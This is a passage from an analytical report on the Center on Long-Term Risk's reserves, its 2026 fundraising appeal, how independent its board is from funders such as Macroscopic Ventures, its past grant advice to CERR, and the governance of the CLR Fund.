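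The basis of the three-month target has also changed each year. The 2022 target was a quarter of all spending in the first period, and the 2023 target came from the next year's budget. The 2024 target was £452,000, "based on spending in 2024", although a quarter of that year's total spending would be £589,000. Without depreciation, grants and dilapidations, a quarter would be about £455,000, so the trustees probably left out most or all of those costs. A fall in the target therefore does not show that CLR became cheaper to run.

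CLR comfortably passed its own test by any of these measures at the end of 2024. It had about £2.19 million in the bank after subtracting liabilities and restricted funds, enough for 17 months of spending at its planned 2025 rate.

### The goal for 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026 to maintain twelve months of reserves and help pay for up to five new staff and computing power for experiments.

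The $400,000 appeal looks like an effort to fund growth. CLR had budgeted for income of £1,973,593 in 2025 and a surplus of £477,576, on top of its existing reserves. If the year went to plan, CLR could have covered twelve months of spending at a much higher rate than in 2025. But if donors gave less than budgeted, CLR may have needed some of the $400,000 just to keep reserves at the target.

As of October 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page listed no budget for 2026 and gave no result for the appeal.

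## Judging the board's independence from its funders

Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of Macroscopic Ventures, one of the main funders of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), chaired CLR's board for its first two years as an English charity, from July 2021 to July 2023. For part of that time, CLR's staff advised Macroscopic on its grants. Donnelly's departure ended the clearest overlap, but some ties remain. Three of the five current trustees have worked for a funder at some point, although the evidence for one is weak and the dates for another are missing.

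### What the board decides

The trustees are unpaid and elect new trustees themselves. In its accounts for 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk says they look for people with expertise and experience relevant to its work and mission. Because the trustees are also the charity's only members, nobody outside the board can vote on who joins it.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2021, the board's main role is to choose CLR's leaders, decide its structure, resolve conflicts at the highest level and advise the leaders on important questions. The trustees also review senior managers' pay each year and appoint the managers of the CLR Fund. They delegate daily operations to senior managers.

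| Trustee | Term | Other roles at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly (chair) | 7 July 2021 to 3 July 2023 | None documented |
| Daniel Kestenholz | 7 July to 15 September 2021 | Part-time operations analyst until 2020 |
| Jonas Vollmer | Since 7 July 2021 | Director until June 2020; CLR Fund manager until 2021 |
| Max Daniel | Since 13 September 2021 | Former executive director, when CLR was still the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) |
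| Tobias Baumann | Since 1 December 2021 | CLR Fund manager since 2021 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | Since 18 January 2022 | CLR Fund manager, 2021 to 2022 |
| Stefan Torges | Since 3 July 2023 (2 July in two sets of accounts) | Director of operations until June 2023; CLR Fund manager since 2021 |

The Charity Commission's *Trustees Center on Long-Term Risk*, the official list of current trustees, showed no changes as of spring 2026. It does not identify a chair, and CLR has not named one in its accounts since Donnelly left. Daniel signed all three sets of accounts.

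CLR's 2021 review gives a slightly different history, in which Vollmer replaced David Althaus on the board in December 2021. But Althaus was never a trustee of the English charity, and Vollmer had been one since July, so the review probably describes the board that oversaw CLR while it was still part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

A former trustee's influence can last because of how new trustees join. Donnelly, a co-founder of Macroscopic, was on the board when Daniel, Baumann and Nguyen joined, and left at almost the same time as Torges arrived. If CLR followed its stated procedure, Donnelly had a vote on at least three of the five people who now govern it. Donnelly's resignation therefore did not make the board newly independent, although that vote does not make the trustees Macroscopic's representatives.

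### Changes of director

The management has changed much more often than the board. Vollmer left as director in June 2020, and at the end of that year the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying out a replacement, whom it did not name. By the end of 2021 it had divided authority among lead researchers. Jesse Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo each set research priorities for themselves and anyone on their team, while Torges ran operations and community-building. Kokotajlo left the senior management team in April 2022.

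In July 2023, Donnelly left the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and Torges moved onto it from management. Clifton became executive director in August, which returned CLR to a single head. CLR reported all three changes in its accounts for that year without giving reasons.

Clifton stepped down in January 2025 and took an advisory and research role. The trustees chose two successors from inside CLR, Tristan Cook as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left that August. As of CLR's 2025 fundraiser, Cook was still managing director and Niels Warncke led the empirical research.

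The same five trustees have served through all the changes since August 2023. They now have more continuous experience running CLR than its top managers, so their outside ties matter more.

### Trustees who have worked for funders

Donnelly's ties to Macroscopic are the strongest reason to question the board's independence. As chair, Donnelly helped decide who led CLR, and Macroscopic supplied money that CLR said it might struggle to operate without. But co-founding a nonprofit does not prove that someone still controls it years later. The Swiss commercial register records a foundation's board members and authorized signatories, so it should show whether Donnelly sat on Macroscopic's board during those two years.

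Torges was also managing director of Macroscopic and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants there, according to *Stefan Torges*, a staff profile at the research organization Forethought. The profile gives no dates for the job, but it may well have overlapped with the trusteeship, since Torges was in CLR's management until June 2023 and became a trustee the next month.

The evidence about Vollmer is weaker. *Jonas Vollmer*, a page in an unofficial index of the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a description of him as "a VC at Macroscopic Ventures" (a venture capitalist), apparently from an April 2025 post. Vollmer was a trustee then. This passing description doesn't prove that he held a formal position at Macroscopic, and the firm's own staff list would be better evidence.

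Daniel works for a different funder, Coefficient Giving. According to its *Max Daniel*, Daniel joined in November 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and is now a senior program officer. Open Philanthropy's earlier *Max Daniel* places Daniel in its program for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, and Forethought's *Max Daniel* gives a different title, chief of staff. CLR names Coefficient Giving as a donor, but Open Philanthropy's known grant to EAF came before Daniel joined. Daniel's job creates a conflict only when CLR seeks or receives money from Coefficient Giving, and CLR does not say when it last did.

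Daniel also chairs Forethought, where Torges is head of strategic initiatives. Forethought is not among CLR's named donors, so this ties the two trustees to each other rather than to a funder. They could still find it awkward to oppose each other.

Neither Baumann nor Nguyen has a documented post at a funder, and no trustee has one linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or its main funder, Jaan Tallinn.

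The related-party totals in the accounts do not reliably reflect these jobs. An ordinary job at a funder does not usually make that funder a related party, so the total can fall while a trustee still works for a donor. The total can also include money unrelated to Macroscopic. In its first accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed furniture and equipment from EAF under related parties. If it treated EAF's American sister charity the same way, Tallinn's 2021 grant, which was to pass through that charity, would count too. The 81 percent of income that came from related parties in the first period therefore does not measure Macroscopic's share.

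### CLR's advice to Macroscopic

CLR also influenced where Macroscopic's money went. According to CLR's review of 2020, it started advising Macroscopic on grants in 2019, the year Macroscopic began as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). CLR's staff made their first grant recommendations in 2021, when CERR was paying for much of CLR's work.

CERR acted partly on their advice in three decisions that year:

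- It invested in Anthropic, then a new AI company.
- It committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate.
- It gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry under the funder's former name, dates the $15 million to early May 2021 and the $3 million to September. Together, the two sums were almost ten times CLR's budget for that year. CLR, a charity with about fourteen staff, could probably influence the use of more money by advising CERR than by spending its own.

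In the review of 2021, CLR was satisfied with the size and rigor of its recommendations from this work but said it had failed to investigate causes and interventions systematically. Instead, staff had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through people they already knew.

The Carnegie Mellon grant shows how small that network was. Conitzer had written a 2020 paper with Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student who had once worked at FRI. In August 2021 the CLR Fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship totaling $100,000. Its managers said the money would be especially useful because Oesterheld was likely to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon. CERR committed its $3 million the following month. CLR had a personal connection to both grants, though none of this is improper and Oesterheld's work was directly relevant to the lab's subject.

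CLR was even closer to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Three CLR staff members set it up, and Lewis Hammond, a 2021 CLR research fellow, later joined them. Hammond is the foundation's research director, according to its *Trustees' report for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024). CLR also gave the new foundation administrative support.

Later, the foundation gave CLR the grant for its work on spitefulness. CERR had endowed the foundation with $15 million, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. So CLR advised a funder to create a grantmaker, helped to staff it, and then received money from it. The grant came years after the founding and paid for a specific project, so it seems unlikely to have been a reward for the advice. It matters more whether people with ties to CLR took part in the decision to award it. The foundation's conflict-of-interest records, if it publishes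 any, might show this.

CLR planned to continue advising CERR in 2022. In the first accounts, approved in October 2023, the trustees described the advice as something CLR had done "in the past", and they have used the same phrase since. The formal advice therefore seems to have ended by around the time Donnelly left the board. Nothing CLR has published suggests that its staff advised on CERR's grants to CLR.

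### Conflict rules and disclosure

CLR states in all three sets of accounts that it follows a conflict-of-interest policy in every decision. The Charity Commission's *Governance Center on Long-Term Risk* lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest. That entry shows only that CLR has reported having one. It does not include the policy's text or show how often a trustee has stepped aside.

Under conflict-of-interest policies, a trustee typically declares an interest and leaves the decision to the others. This works when one trustee has a conflict, but less well when several do. If Vollmer and Torges both had to withdraw from a decision about Macroscopic, three trustees would remain, one of whom works for another funder. Those three might decide well, but they would still be colleagues of the two who withdrew.

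CLR's disclosures are incomplete. In each set of accounts, the trustees say that CLR is affiliated with Macroscopic, receives funding from it, and has advised on its grants. They do not mention Donnelly's part in founding Macroscopic or any trustee's job there. The first set also lists an affiliation with the Cooperative AI Foundation, but the next two sets do not.

CLR's related-party note for 2023 itemizes £7.99 of food expenses for one trustee and about £5,000 in travel and accommodation for a volunteer who was a lead researcher's romantic partner. It does not name the related parties from whom CLR received £1.63 million. The small items suggest that CLR takes disclosure seriously, but readers would need those names to judge the board's independence.

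CLR's website has had a similar gap. An earlier version of its transparency page names all five trustees but leaves Macroscopic out of its examples of institutional donors, which are Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Community Foundation for Ireland. The page is dated December 2021, but it lists Torges as a trustee and links to documents for 2024, so CLR must have edited it later without changing the date. By the time of that edit, CLR had already acknowledged how much it depended on CERR.

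The October 2026 version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's page, by contrast, lists Macroscopic first among the institutional donors but mentions the board without naming its members. Neither version alone would have let a reader compare the trustees with the full list of main donors.

Omitting Macroscopic was more serious, because the Charity Commission's register names trustees but not donors. Someone who relied on the page CLR had set up for this purpose would have missed one of its most important funders. However, the earlier list was only a set of examples, and CLR disclosed the affiliation in its accounts from October 2023.

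### The CLR Fund

The rules for the CLR Fund are clearer than those for the rest of CLR's money. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, three managers decide on grants by simple majority. They do not make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects, because of the conflict of interest. CLR also said in 2020 that the fund would operate independently of CERR.

The fund's three managers are Baumann, Torges and Cooper, the former lead researcher. Baumann and Torges are also trustees and can approve a grant even if Cooper disagrees, so the fund is not a check on the board. The fund is also not fully separate from Macroscopic in practice, since Torges has at some point overseen grants there too.

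The ban on grants to CLR stops the managers from using restricted donations to pay its salaries and rent, but they can still support people close to CLR. In May 2024, for example, EAF paid Warncke £3,200 on the fund's advice for a project with CLR's staff before Warncke joined as a fellow. Warncke now leads CLR's empirical research. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has since published research as part of CLR's team, received about $83,000 for graduate studies in 2020 and 2021. Such grants are to be expected from a fund that exists partly to train researchers in a tiny field, but they mean that the managers often judge applicants whom CLR already knows or may want to hire.

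The fund publishes a list of 46 grants, with the date, amount and managers responsible for each. It gives reasons for many of the older grants, but only a one-line description of those paid from 2022 to 2026. When the University of Michigan received $251,060 in 2021 for research on bargaining between AI agents, the managers wrote that they had disagreed about the merit of the work. This is some evidence that they don't simply approve each other's choices.

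The board's reporting also contains a minor error. In the 2024 accounts, the trustees say that the fund made three grants totaling £128,874, but the fund's list shows nine grants paid by CLR that year, for about the same total. The trustees reported three grants, plus four by EAF, for both 2023 and 2024, so they probably updated the amounts and forgot to update the counts. The list is the better source for what the fund did.

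The fund held £127,507 at the end of 2024, and it lists only three grants from then to the end of March 2026, worth about £6,000 in total. Control of the fund therefore matters much less to CLR's independence than control of CLR's unrestricted money, which was almost £2.52 million on the same date in 2024.

### How much the overlap matters

A funder with a seat on the board can influence a charity without attaching conditions to a grant. Managers may avoid work that the funder would dislike, because the funder helps decide their pay and whether they keep their jobs. CLR had a further reason to be careful while it advised Macroscopic, since blunt advice could have annoyed the organization that paid many of its bills.

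In CLR's defense, very few donors care about s-risks, and the people who know enough about these risks to govern CLR are likely to know, work for or become its funders. A board without ties to the funders might be more independent but less able to tell good research from bad. CLR also disclosed its affiliation with Macroscopic and its advisory role, which an organization trying to hide a conflict would not have done.

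This explains well why CLR takes money from people it knows, but is less convincing as a reason for making one of them chair. SFF recommended more than $1.3 million for CLR in 2023 without any known link to a trustee, so a large funder does not need a place on the board. The trustees also choose new trustees, and could look for one or two with no ties to funders or to CLR's past management.

Shared aims reduce the risk, because a funder and a charity that both want to prevent s-risks will usually agree. But they could disagree about AI companies. CLR is drafting policies that it wants such companies to adopt, and Macroscopic invested in one of them, Anthropic, partly on CLR's advice. If Macroscopic still holds shares, it has a financial interest in a company that CLR may need to criticize. There is no evidence that CLR has softened its work for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to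 tell if it had, because CLR keeps much of its research private.

The trustees and main funders are best placed to judge whether CLR as a whole is a good use of its donors' money, but those groups overlap, so outside evaluation would help. At the end of 2020, CLR planned to ask outside experts to assess the quality and impact of its work. A year later, it wrote that it lacked systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers", and had not had the capacity to fix this. It added that its unusual priorities made the problem hard to solve. More recently, it has submitted papers to journals and conferences and asked outside researchers to comment on drafts, but this tests individual papers rather than the organization as a whole.

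The same 2021 review contains the only public hint of how the board has handled a serious internal dispute. CLR's staff generally thought the board had been effective, but they disagreed about how well it had resolved "one incident in particular", which CLR did not describe. CLR also said it had added two policies that year in response to a staff incident, which may or may not have been the same one. Donnelly was chair at the time, but nothing in the review connects the disagreement to Macroscopic or any other funder.
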